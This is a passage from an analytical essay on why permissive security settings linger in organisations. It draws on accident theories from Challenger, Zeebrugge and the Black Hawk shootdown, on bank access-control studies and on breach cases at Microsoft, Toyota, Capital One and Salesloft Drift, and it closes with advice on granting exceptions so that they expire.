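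There is little direct evidence that fear of blame keeps permissions open. Tamnoon's *Fixing Over-Permissive IAM* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, attributes growing repair backlogs to the risk of breaking live systems but does not measure that risk. Engineers are not indifferent to breaches, since 211 of the 221 operators said they felt responsible for keeping their systems secure. The calculation shows that someone with ordinary incentives could reasonably leave a dangerous permission open, but how many people do so for this reason has yet to be measured.

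### When leaving it open is the right choice

The argument for removal relies heavily on the 0.1% yearly chance of a breach, which is too high for an ordinary permission. A company with 1,000 leftover permissions, each carrying that risk, would expect one £5 million breach a year, and few companies could survive that for long. If all 1,000 together created a 2% yearly chance of such a breach, the average permission would account for £100 a year, and a removal with an expected cost of £1,000 would take ten years to pay for itself. The 0.1% figure suits an unusually dangerous permission, such as full control of a customer database from the open internet. The benefit also depends on how much the removal reduces the risk, which is very little if another role gives the same people the same access.

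An engineer who leaves an ordinary permission in place may be serving the company well, at least while removing it takes a lot of work. Automated removal changes this mainly by making each permission easier to remove and easier to restore.

Some dangerous permissions should also stay for a time. In the example, if the company will shut the system down within ten weeks, it gains little by removing the permission separately. If an outage would cost £1 million instead of £50,000, the expected cost of removal rises to £20,000, equal to four years of breach risk. The company should then find out what depends on the permission before removing it. It may learn that the permission still has a purpose, as with the code that saves crash reports.

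An engineer is seldom the right person to decide alone whether to leave a setting open. They may not know how much harm a breach would do, and their personal risk from an outage or a breach is out of proportion to the organization's. A manager responsible for both is better placed to decide and can record the reasons. An engineer who leaves the setting open without telling anyone may reach the same result, but the next person to find it will have to work through the decision again.

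A broad permission can also be harmless because of where it is. AWS Fundamentals calls a wildcard a "non-event" in a separate test account that holds nothing valuable and has no connection to live systems. Spending a day narrowing it would be a waste. But this holds only while the account stays empty and isolated, and an engineer who later copies real customer data into it will get no error message.

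## Finding out why an organisation stopped noticing

An engineer's incentives can explain why one person leaves a permission open, but other people could also close it. Security staff run scans, managers read the results and auditors check both. If a setting stays open for years where all of them can see it, part of the explanation must lie in the organisation. Research on industrial and military accidents offers three theories of how this happens. They are easy to confuse because all three describe a gradual decline that insiders take for normal work, but each identifies a different cause and so suggests a different remedy.

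### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. NASA had been finding damage to these seals after flights for years. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken the agency's own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to study misconduct, but she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules.

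Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she changed her mind more than a year into the project, when she compared the three most controversial decisions with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it before each flight until Challenger. Commission members wrongly took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done the review and allowed an exception.

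Engineers gradually came to accept worse damage through these reviews, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. When they found damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit for damage, and when the next flight came back safely, that limit became a precedent. Later damage was a little worse, but engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

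The evidence at the time was also less clear than it looked afterwards. Several undamaged flights might follow a repair, which suggested it had worked. Some damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Senior reviewers saw little of this, because day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review had shrunk to ten minutes and two pages by the top level. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was without anyone hiding it. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that newcomers who object often go along once they learn the reasoning behind earlier decisions.

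Popular versions of the theory tend to leave out Vaughan's point about rules. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, from the American chemical engineers' institute, describes people who consciously violate a limit, suffer no harm and so become more willing to do it again. An investigator who uses that version will look for rule-breakers. Vaughan's version gives a reason to read the properly signed exceptions too, because the standard at NASA changed through them.

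### Rasmussen and the pressure of cost and workload

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, drew his theory from several disasters, including those at the Bhopal chemical plant and the Chernobyl reactor. He described in most detail the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he traced the accident to decisions by people in different departments and companies. Some decisions, about equipment, lorry loads and passenger numbers, made the ship less stable. Others, about scheduling, berths and crews' working patterns, changed how it docked. Each person was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined.

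In Rasmussen's model, people can do their work in many ways, within three limits. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves the work away from the first two limits and towards the third. People vary their methods from day to day and tend to keep the variations that save money or effort.

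People may get no warning as they approach the limit of safe operation. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, and a person who breaches one layer sees no effect because the others still hold. How close that person is to an accident therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers. An engineer who opens a database to the company's whole internal network may rely on the firewall around that network, while a colleague relaxes the firewall because the databases behind it require passwords.

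Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and expected safety campaigns to work only while someone kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the unsafe limit visible and let people practise working near it.

### Snook and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters policing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes the shootdown to practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

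He argues that written procedures coordinate units when they depend closely on one another, but on most days they hardly do. Each unit adapts the procedures to its own work, usually sensibly, and nothing tests whether the adapted practices still fit together. When the units do come to depend on one another, each assumes that the others are following the written rules. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force's civilian head writing in 1993 that flights supporting UN peacekeeping needed no special training programmes because "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

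### One loosened check, three explanations

Suppose a security team introduces an automatic check to block any software release with a known security flaw. The team starts it in report-only mode for a month. The check records 40 flawed releases, and no attack follows. A year later it is still in report-only mode.

If deviance has become normal, the team will have examined the 40 cases, found reasons why none was dangerous, and extended the trial. It will have compared the next month's 50 cases with those 40 rather than with zero. By the end of the year, the count is 120 a month and the file contains twelve signed extensions, each with a reasonable analysis.

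On Rasmussen's theory, everyone has a reason to leave the check as it is, even if nobody believes that 120 is safe. Blocking would delay releases and bring the security team many complaints. If this explanation is right, the count should rise before deadlines and in the busiest teams, and other safeguards that slow releases should be weakening at the same time.

Practical drift can happen without the count rising. The company's written standard says that the check blocks flawed releases, so the payments team stops inspecting its releases by hand. The security team knows that the check only records flaws, but doesn't know that the payments team relies on it to block them. Both teams discover the misunderstanding when a flawed release reaches customers.

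### What researchers saw inside banks

None of the three theories came from the study of access rights. Researchers at Dartmouth College gathered some of the most relevant evidence by visiting banks rather than by investigating a breach. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes their visits to retail and investment banks, including three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank.

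Excess access came largely from job changes, because employees who moved gained the rights for the new job but rarely lost the old ones. IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career from their access rights. The researchers heard of cases in which 50% to 90% of the people who could use a data store also had leftover access to information they no longer needed. Because bank staff chose these examples, the figures show how bad the problem can get, not how common it is.

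When someone joined a department, the usual request was to copy the rights of whichever colleague had the most, so the newcomer also received rights that colleague no longer needed. The effect resembles the moving standard at NASA, except that nobody at the bank assessed the risk and declared it acceptable.

Sinclair and colleagues also describe how rights that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An accounts clerk is promoted but keeps the right to write cheques so he can help at busy times. If his new job also lets him edit the cheque records, he can steal money and hide the theft. Whoever let him keep the old right and whoever granted the new one both acted sensibly, much like the decision-makers at Zeebrugge.

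The review was difficult partly because many employees had several bosses, each for a different project, so no single manager knew what access an employee needed. While the investment bank was reviewing its staff's access, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 organisational changes in a few months. The reviewers had to work from a snapshot because keeping up with the changes would have left no time for the review. In *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, Schneier (2009) describes the same episode as 1,000 role changes and concludes that organisations must give employees either too much access or too little.

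The review removed 30% to 50% of most employees' active rights. Some of those rights were necessary, partly because of undocumented dependencies between applications. In an early stage, employees voluntarily gave up a total of 15% of their access to applications. Some of them evidently knew they had more than they needed and had kept it until someone asked.

Other organisations had made their exceptions knowingly and were still aware of them. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* collects anecdotes from finance, medicine and energy. An oil refinery required a password to enter its control room and wrote the password on the door, because anyone might need to get in during a fire. Several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's records, since wrongly refusing a request could lead to a death. In another anecdote,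 a company's head of information security reportedly began each day by working around policies his own group had introduced, which is close to what Rasmussen would expect.

In finance, by contrast, a contact said no one had any idea "who has access to what, or why". In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) later studied 52 people at four companies and called current practice "dysfunctional at best". *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts from a similar concern, that the people who make security decisions often don't see access problems.

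Many of the leftover rights at the banks therefore fit none of the accident theories well. NASA's engineers saw the damage and argued about it before they came to accept it. But when a bank employee changed jobs, a right became unnecessary without anyone at the bank ever noticing.

### The problem of hindsight

An investigator who starts from a disaster already knows which warnings mattered. Rasmussen observed that people never follow work instructions exactly, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a rule. Drift may be just as easy to find. If nearly every organisation drifts, finding drift in the ones that failed does little to explain why they failed.

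Accident reports alone can't show how much more likely an accident is in organisations that have drifted, because that also depends on how common drift is in the organisations nobody investigates. Suppose that ten of 1,000 companies have a serious accident, and investigators find drift in nine of them. If 80% of the other 990 companies have drifted too, the chance of an accident is 9 in 801 (1.1%) with drift and 1 in 199 (0.5%) without it, so companies that drift have about twice the risk. If only 20% of the 990 have drifted, the chances are 9 in 207 (4.3%) and 1 in 793 (0.13%), so companies that drift have more than thirty times the risk.

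Vaughan's defence against the charge that she read later knowledge back into earlier decisions is that she worked from what people wrote before the accident. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, and she obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch through a freedom-of-information request. This is a good defence, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection, because she studied the boosters only after one of them had destroyed a shuttle. She also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the charts for other shuttle components, and more than 700 parts were in the same official failure category as the boosters. NASA had evidently accepted known flaws in much of the shuttle, and nobody has compared the flaws that led to disaster with those that did not.

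Vaughan notes a related bias in how people judged the reforms NASA made after Challenger. When a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, people focused on the reforms that had failed, while any accidents the reforms had prevented went unseen.

Hindsight is easier to avoid with software settings, because a researcher can follow every setting from the day someone grants it, whether or not anything goes wrong. Smetters and Good (2009), in *How users use access control*, made a start on this by analysing more than ten years of access settings from one company's document-sharing systems. Records like these can show whether settings loosen over time and under what conditions. Measuring how much the loosening adds to the risk of a breach would also require comparing companies that had breaches with companies that did not.

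### Theories that fit every accident

Another complaint is that the drift theories explain too much. Vaughan herself has suggested that similar slides lie behind drug use in professional sport and the collapse of the energy company Enron. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, and Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) applied Snook's book to the case the same month. Challenger and the Black Hawk shootdown also have rival explanations. According to Astronomy magazine, the leading explanation of Challenger before Vaughan's book was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony ahead of criticism. Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the Black Hawk shootdown as a result of inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisations involved.

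Pieces of insulating foam had broken off on earlier shuttle flights, and NASA had come to accept this before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) uses Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" in a heading, but this doesn't independently confirm her theory, because the board had hired her and she wrote one of the report's chapters. After Challenger, the managers whom the commission had faulted transferred or retired early, and a similar pattern returned under different people. That counts against any explanation based on a few bad managers, though it doesn't show which theory of the organisation is right.

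Defenders of these theories can reasonably reply that an accident has causes at several levels, so more than one account of it may be true. But then showing that a theory fits another accident adds almost no support for it. The theories make different predictions about smaller events, such as whether the number of flawed releases rises before a deadline, and a company can check those predictions every month.

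### Too few people

Perhaps the company has noticed its old settings but has nobody free to deal with them. Security Magazine's *Study finds rampant lapses in securing access to sensitive information* reports a 2019 survey in which 57% of respondents could not keep up with requests to change access. A firm with an interest in the subject promoted the survey, but the figure is plausible. Similarly, NASA cut its safety staff before both shuttle accidents.

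The investment bank is a counterexample. Its head of information security told Sinclair and colleagues that "Funding and resources have never been much of an issue", and the bank had programmers ready to build any security tools it could not buy. Yet it had accumulated enough surplus access for a single review to make large cuts. This case shows that money alone doesn't prevent the problem, though staffing may still matter elsewhere.

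A staff shortage also fits Rasmussen's theory, in which workload is one of the pressures that push people towards the unsafe limit. It is more of an alternative to Vaughan's, because an overworked team knows that a setting is wrong but hasn't had time to fix it, while a team that has normalised the setting would leave it alone even if it had time.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

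In the example of the report-only check, an investigator could start with the twelve extensions. If the reviewers compared the number of flawed releases with the previous month's each time and never mentioned the original target of zero, the standard has probably moved as Vaughan describes. The investigator could then show them the original target and the first month's figures, without the later approvals, and ask whether they would accept 120 flawed releases today. If they refuse, precedent probably explains much of why they kept approving extensions. If they agree that 120 is too many but say that blocking would make them miss a deadline, pressure to meet the deadline is the better explanation.

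To look for practical drift, the investigator should ask the security team and the payments team separately what the check does. Different answers would be strong evidence of drift, and asking both teams could take only an afternoon. A harmless test release with a deliberate flaw would provide the same evidence without relying on anyone's account. If both teams know that the check doesn't block anything, Snook's theory does not explain why it stayed that way.

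Ordinary changes in the business provide further tests. Rasmussen's theory gains support if the number of flawed releases falls in a quarter with no major deadlines and rises again afterwards, with the same staff and about as many releases. If the company hires two more people and they switch the check to blocking within weeks, the team was short of staff, but if they study the file and sign a thirteenth extension, it probably wasn't.

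The investigator should ask these questions before an incident if possible, because afterwards people have reason to say they always had doubts. It also helps to ask people which exceptions they know about before showing them a list. If nobody mentions the setting and nobody recognises it on the list, the company probably lost track of it when someone changed jobs, as the banks did. More staff or a stricter attitude to risk would then do little good unless somebody also told the staff that the setting existed.

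## Reading breach reports for settings that should have ended

Outsiders can rarely interview a company's staff about its old exceptions, and few companies publish a list of them. Breach reports are one of the few ways to follow a single setting inside a named company over several years. But their purpose is usually to explain an intrusion, so parts of the setting's history are often missing.

### Seven questions for a breach report

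Most breaches need several faults at once. The reader should first list the faults, pick out each control that somebody loosened or left loose, and then ask the same questions about each one separately:

1. What did someone loosen?
2. For what purpose?
3. When should it have ended?
4. Who owned it?
5. How long did it last?
6. What signals did people miss?
7. What finally ended it?

Readers can classify a setting as temporary, mistaken or deliberate largely from its purpose and end date. A planned end date, or a purpose that had clearly been served, suggests that the setting was temporary. Classifying it as a deliberate risk requires some sign that a person knew of the danger and accepted it. If no record of the reason survives, the setting is classed as "unknown", as it would be in an inventory.

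Reporters often confuse how long the setting was open, how long it stayed open past its end date, and how long the attackers used it. For example, a six-week intrusion may depend on a permission granted six years earlier.

It also helps to mark each answer as stated, inferred or missing, and to note who supplied it, because a company describing its own breach has reasons to choose its words carefully, and its first account may be wrong.

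### A signing key that Microsoft meant to retire

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

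When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token that identifies the user and signs it with a secret key. The email service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had already automated key replacement for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no system for alerting staff to the age of active keys. The 2016 key therefore still worked in June 2023, 27 months after its planned retirement.

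Microsoft apparently paused key rotation to avoid another outage. The key's planned retirement date and the planned move to automatic rotation both suggest that Microsoft expected the pause to end. Microsoft may instead have accepted the risk deliberately, if someone there decided that old keys were safer than more outages. But the Cyber Safety Review Board did not describe anyone making that assessment, and it named no owner for the key or for the decision to stop rotating, so the pause was more likely a temporary setting that stayed in place.

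The incentives resemble those of the engineer who inherits an old migration role. Key rotation had just contributed to an outage that customers noticed, while key theft was only a possibility.

The intrusion also depended on a mistake, because a consumer key should have worked only for consumer email. Customers had asked for a single place to look up the signing keys of the consumer and business systems, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that checks tokens. As a result, some applications, including email, accepted either kind of key. The board concluded that without this error the hackers could not have reached the State Department or any other business or government customer this way. Retiring the 2016 key on time would have stopped this intrusion, but anyone who stole a newer key could still have exploited the error.

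The State Department noticed the hackers before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been mistaken for normal use, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The board's dates for what followed are hard to reconcile. It says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June but did not discover that the hackers were using it until 26 June.

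The board argued that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for ageing keys. The first two claims are convincing, but an alert would have helped only if somebody acted on it, and the outage had given staff a reason not to. Even retiring the key on time might not have kept the hackers out for good. They began phishing, or trying to trick users into giving them access, almost as soon as the key stopped working. But phishing would probably have been much less effective than the forged tokens, which could open almost any account on the service.

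Nobody has established how the hackers obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation that attributed the leak to a file saved during a system crash. It told the board in November that it had found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct the explanation until March 2024. Anyone who relied on the original version would have thought the theft was solved. The case for retiring the key doesn't depend on how the hackers got it, because a key that Microsoft no longer accepted would have been useless in 2023.

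### An old test application with access to corporate email

Another group broke into Microsoft's own email in late November 2023. Microsoft (2024) announced on 19 January that the group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard and attributes to the Russian state, had got into an old test account and used that account's permissions to read email belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. According to Microsoft, the hackers were at first looking for information about themselves.

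A longer technical report from Microsoft shows that the hackers used the test account only to get in. They tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts and guessed the password for one in an old test environment. The account did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. From there they took over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created new applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new applications a role that could open mailboxes. A reader of only the January announcement would have blamed the account's permissions and missed the old application.

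The application was probably a temporary setting that stayed, because tests normally end and Microsoft called it a "legacy" application. But Microsoft did not explain who gave it access to corporate systems, when, or why. Somebody may have granted the access by mistake, or the application may have had a continuing use.

The missing multifactor authentication may not have resulted from anyone loosening a setting. Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the test environment today, mandatory policy would ensure that the protection was on. This suggests that Microsoft had tightened its rules for new systems without applying them to this old one. An investigator who searches only for changed settings will miss those that became permissive because the rules changed, so comparing old systems with the current rules is also useful.

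Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, and traced it through its own logs. It did not disclose how long the application had held its access or whether anyone had questioned it earlier. In its January announcement, Microsoft reported no evidence that the hackers had reached source code. By March, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it had disclosed that they had reached some of its source code and internal systems.

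### Toyota's public servers

In May 2023, Toyota disclosed that vehicle data belonging to 2.15 million users in Japan had been publicly available for about a decade. Insurance Journal's *Toyota Blames Human Error for Leak of Vehicle Data* (2023) reports that these users were almost everyone who had signed up for Toyota's main cloud services since 2012. The data, which included vehicle locations, was exposed from 6 November 2013 to 17 April 2023, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Toyota drivers have had data exposed*.

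Toyota's *再発防止策のご報告* (2023), a Japanese-language report on causes and remedies, attributes the exposure to a staff member who misunderstood a setting and made a server public, and to staff who stored personal data on servers that were already public. One person could make a server public without anyone else's approval, and Toyota Connected, the contractor running the servers, had no adequate system for catching an unsuitable choice. Neither the people who later managed the servers nor their colleagues noticed the exposure for years.

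This is a mistaken setting, since nobody intended to expose customer data even briefly. The second explanation is harder to classify because Toyota did not say why those servers were already public. There may have been a good reason, in which case the mistake was putting personal data on them, much as an engineer might copy real customer records into an otherwise harmless test account.

Toyota's remedies were suited to a mistake. It promised to block public settings that break its rules, monitor its cloud servers continuously and retrain staff, and it required Toyota Connected to report on compliance twice a year. A compulsory end date might also have helped, even though the setting was never meant to be temporary. If public access had needed yearly renewal, Toyota would have had nine chances to notice this exposure before April 2023, but only a renewal that included checking what was public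 would have helped.

After the first disclosure, Toyota checked all the cloud environments that Toyota Connected managed and found more exposures. On 31 May it announced that data from the navigation systems of about 260,000 customers in Japan had been accessible from February 2015 to May 2023. Files from overseas dealers, which included customers' names and addresses, had been accessible from October 2016 to May 2023. Toyota found no evidence that anyone had misused or copied the data. The services that used the Japanese system had closed by the time of the announcement, so the mistaken setting may have left the data public after the services ended.

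### Capital One's over-broad role

In 2019 an intruder obtained personal data on more than 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. Weaver's *The OCC Fines Capital One Bank for 2019 Cybersecurity Breach* identifies the intruder as a former AWS employee who got in through a misconfigured firewall, a program that filters web traffic. According to Security Magazine, the intruder stole credentials for the firewall's AWS role and on 22 March used the role to list all of the bank's storage containers, which a firewall has no obvious need to do.

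Security Magazine describes a well-known way to steal such credentials: an attacker tricks a server into requesting the temporary credentials for its own role and handing them over. If the intruder used this method, short-lived credentials would have given the bank little protection. The role's permissions did not expire, and an attacker who can trick the server once can usually get new credentials the same way when the old ones expire.

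The main evidence that the role was too broad by mistake comes from AWS. In a letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies*, AWS executive Stephen Schmidt wrote that Capital One's permissions were "likely broader than intended". AWS was answering a senator who had asked whether its service contributed to the breach, so it had an interest in blaming the customer. The word "likely" also suggests that Schmidt was inferring what the bank intended.

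The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 and found that it had failed to set up effective risk management for its move to the cloud in 2015, as Fortune (2020) reports. These findings criticise the bank's management and do not show when anyone created the role or what it was for. If the bank had granted the broad role for the migration and never narrowed it, the role would be a classic temporary setting. Without evidence of that, the most defensible class is "probably mistaken".

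The regulator also found two problems with the bank's audits. Internal auditors missed "numerous weaknesses", according to Fortune. When they did find some, the board of directors failed to make managers fix them, according to National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*. Better scanning might help find the missed weaknesses, but it wouldn't help with those managers already knew about. It is unclear from these findings whether anyone had noticed the firewall's role. The breach came to light in July 2019, about four months after the intrusion, and the Cloud Security Alliance attributes the discovery to a tip.

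### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

The theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025 shows that a serious breach can involve access that is mostly still in use. Drift was a chat tool owned by Salesloft. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, a service for storing sales and customer records. Each connection used a token that let Drift reach the customer's data without anyone signing in again. Attackers used the stolen tokens for about ten days to copy records from hundreds of companies. Salesloft and Salesforce then revoked all the tokens.

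A company that used Drift every day had granted this access deliberately and still needed it. Nobody had missed an end date, though some customers may have granted more access than the tool required. If a company had tried Drift for a month, stopped using it and never disconnected it, its token would be a temporary permissive setting that stayed. Separating the two groups would require each customer's records of when it connected Drift and when it last used it.

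The stolen records could also have contained credentials that should have been cancelled. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. A customer might paste a key into a support request to solve an urgent problem and forget to cancel it, so the key would still work for anyone who later read the request.

### How the five cases compare

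In the table, "inferred" marks an answer that fits the evidence but that none of the organisations involved stated.

| Question | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard | Toyota, first disclosure | Capital One | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was loosened? | Rotation of signing keys | Limits on a test application | Privacy of cloud servers | Limits on a firewall's role | Access to customer records |
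| Purpose | Avoiding another outage (inferred) | A test (inferred) | None | Unknown | Connecting a chat tool |
| When should it have ended? | March 2021 for the 2016 key | Unknown | It should never have begun | Unknown | When a customer stopped using Drift |
| Owner | Not named | Not named | Staff at a contractor, not named | Not named | Each customer |
| How long did it last? | 27 months past the key's end date | Unknown | Nine years and five months | Unknown | Varied by customer |
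| Missed signals | The key's age, for which there was no alert | None reported | Public status, visible to staff | Audit findings, possibly unrelated | Unknown |
| What ended it? | A customer's alert | Detection of the intrusion | Discovery in 2023, cause not given | A tip about the breach | Mass revocation after the theft |
| Class | Temporary | Probably temporary | Mistaken | Probably mistaken | Mostly deliberate |

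Of the five cases, only the Storm-0558 key has a documented end date that passed. Midnight Blizzard's test application is the only other likely example of a forgotten permission. The Microsoft storage link is a partial example, since it had an end date that someone replaced. These cases show that leftover settings can contribute to serious breaches, but five deliberately chosen cases can't show what share of breaches involve one.

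The lack of named owners in these reports is also hard to interpret. The settings may have had no clear owner, or the organisations may have preferred not to identify an employee in public. Only the first explanation would support a rule that every exception needs a named owner.

### What a set of breaches cannot show

Neither a planned expiry nor a routine review ended any of the five settings before the harm or exposure occurred. Breach reports cover only settings that led to harm or exposure, so they leave out those that people closed in time and those that stayed open without causing harm. The five cases therefore don't show that expiry dates and reviews are ineffective.

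The number of harmless settings matters when a company decides how much to spend on removal, but breach reports don't show it. Suppose that leftover settings cause 50 breaches a year across an industry. If the industry has 100,000 such settings, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a breach in a year. If it has 10 million, the chance is 1 in 200,000.

If a breach costs £5 million and a removal costs £1,000, as in the earlier example, removing an average setting would pay for itself in about five months in the smaller group and 40 years in the larger one. A company with ten million ordinary leftovers should probably look for the few that resemble Microsoft's signing key before it spends much on the rest.

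Breach reports can also make old settings look more dangerous than they are. In the earlier example of a company that grants 40 exceptions a week, long-lived exceptions are about 90% of those in force. If every exception carries the same weekly risk, about 90% of the resulting breaches will involve a long-lived one. A reader might conclude that exceptions become riskier with age, even though the weekly risk never changes. Ending the long-lived exceptions would still remove most of the risk.

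Some settings that seem harmless have caused harm that nobody noticed. The State Department detected Storm-0558 by using a log that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. Without that log, the hackers might have continued for much longer, and anyone who found the 2016 key in the meantime could have assumed it had never caused trouble.

The Cyber Safety Review Board partly addressed the selection problem by looking at other cloud companies. Google had automated key rotation where possible and overhauled its identity systems. Every security practice the board recommended for such systems was already in use at one or more major providers. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but not of how often an old key leads to a theft. The comparison covered only a few companies, which described their own practices, and Google had made its changes after hackers broke into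 its systems in 2009.

Toyota's later search comes closer to measuring the risk of misuse, because the company found those exposures by checking its systems rather than by tracing an attack. The navigation data was open for about 8.2 years and the dealers' files for about 6.6, a total of 14.8 years with no known misuse. If each exposure had carried an 18% chance of misuse a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The search therefore gives reasonable grounds to reject only risks above about 18% a year, and only if Toyota would have detected any misuse.

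A company would need far more observation, about 3,000 setting-years without an incident, to be similarly confident that the risk is below 0.1% a year. It could, for example, follow 1,000 similar settings for three years. It would have to list the settings at the start, keep track of those it closed, and have logs good enough to reveal an intrusion. Leaving 1,000 dangerous settings open for a study would be foolish, so the evidence would have to come from ordinary settings, or from many companies that record how long each setting was open before they closed it.

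## Granting an exception so that it ends

The easiest time to arrange for an exception to end is before it is granted. An engineer who wants an exception will usually supply whatever the approver asks for, such as a reason, an end date or a shorter list of permissions. Once the engineer has the access, they have little reason to answer questions about it.

### The steps of a grant

The internet's naming system has an unusually well-documented kind of exception. Programs called resolvers, many of them run by internet providers, look up the network address behind a name such as example.com. Some also use DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures, to check that the answer is genuine, and withhold any answer that fails. Most failures have come from administrators mismanaging their own signatures, not from attackers. But customers see only that a website has stopped working, and they often blame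 the provider. *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors* (Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues, 2015) describes an exception for this situation, the negative trust anchor, which tells a resolver to skip the check for one named domain.

The approver should begin with the narrowest scope that works. An anchor for one domain leaves the check running for all the others, and a migration may need to read only one database. Where a system doesn't offer a permission that narrow, a short grant is the next best option. ramimac.me's resource collection *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) quotes Google's book on secure systems to this effect.

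The exception also needs a named owner, who receives the reminders and is responsible for it. Because engineers change teams, the record should state what happens when the owner leaves. A safe rule is that the exception ends unless a named successor accepts responsibility for it.

A good written reason lets a stranger tell when the purpose is over. "Copying customer records until the old database is switched off on 30 June" is better than "database migration", which gives no end point. In *Access Service*, an account of access at the software company Segment, Li imagines a busy approver who receives a request for an administrator role to "debug". The approver doesn't know the colleague, or whether read-only access would be enough, and approves the request to get back to work. By contrast, Ebersman and colleagues say that before anyone uses an anchor, trained staff should confirm that the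 failure is a mistake and not an attack, and try to contact the domain's owner.

The system itself should enforce the expiry date. In 2013, an engineer discussing the proposed negative trust anchors on a mailing list predicted that large providers would keep lists of exceptions that "only grow and never lose entries". Evan Hunt, a developer of the widely used DNS software BIND, replied that BIND would probably give each exception one hour by default and a day at most. He added that a restart would erase them all (Hunt, 2013, *Implementation of negative trust anchors?*). The specification that followed requires automatic expiry and recommends a maximum of one week.

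Four years later, a BIND user who needed an exception for at least three months asked how to make it unlimited. Sivaraman (2017), in *NTA (Negative Trust Anchor) lifetime*, replied that the maximum was a week, and that anyone who wanted to break the rule could change the source code. The user could also have renewed the exception about a dozen times. A long exception is therefore possible but laborious, whereas renewing the Microsoft storage link took little work.

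Part of the process is checking whether anybody still needs the exception. Hunt later made BIND repeat the signature check periodically and drop the exception early if the check would succeed without it. A migration has no equivalent check unless the written reason for the exception names an event to check for, such as the old database going offline.

The other test checks that the setting has closed. A resolver may still hold unchecked answers that it stored during the exception, so Ebersman and colleagues recommend deleting them. On Azure, permissions from different roles add up, so removing one role may change nothing if another allows the same action. The most reliable test is to attempt the action and confirm that the system blocks it. This test should run repeatedly, since someone may reopen the setting. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on the company's security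 programme, similarly concludes that basic protections last only if they are validated continuously rather than audited periodically.

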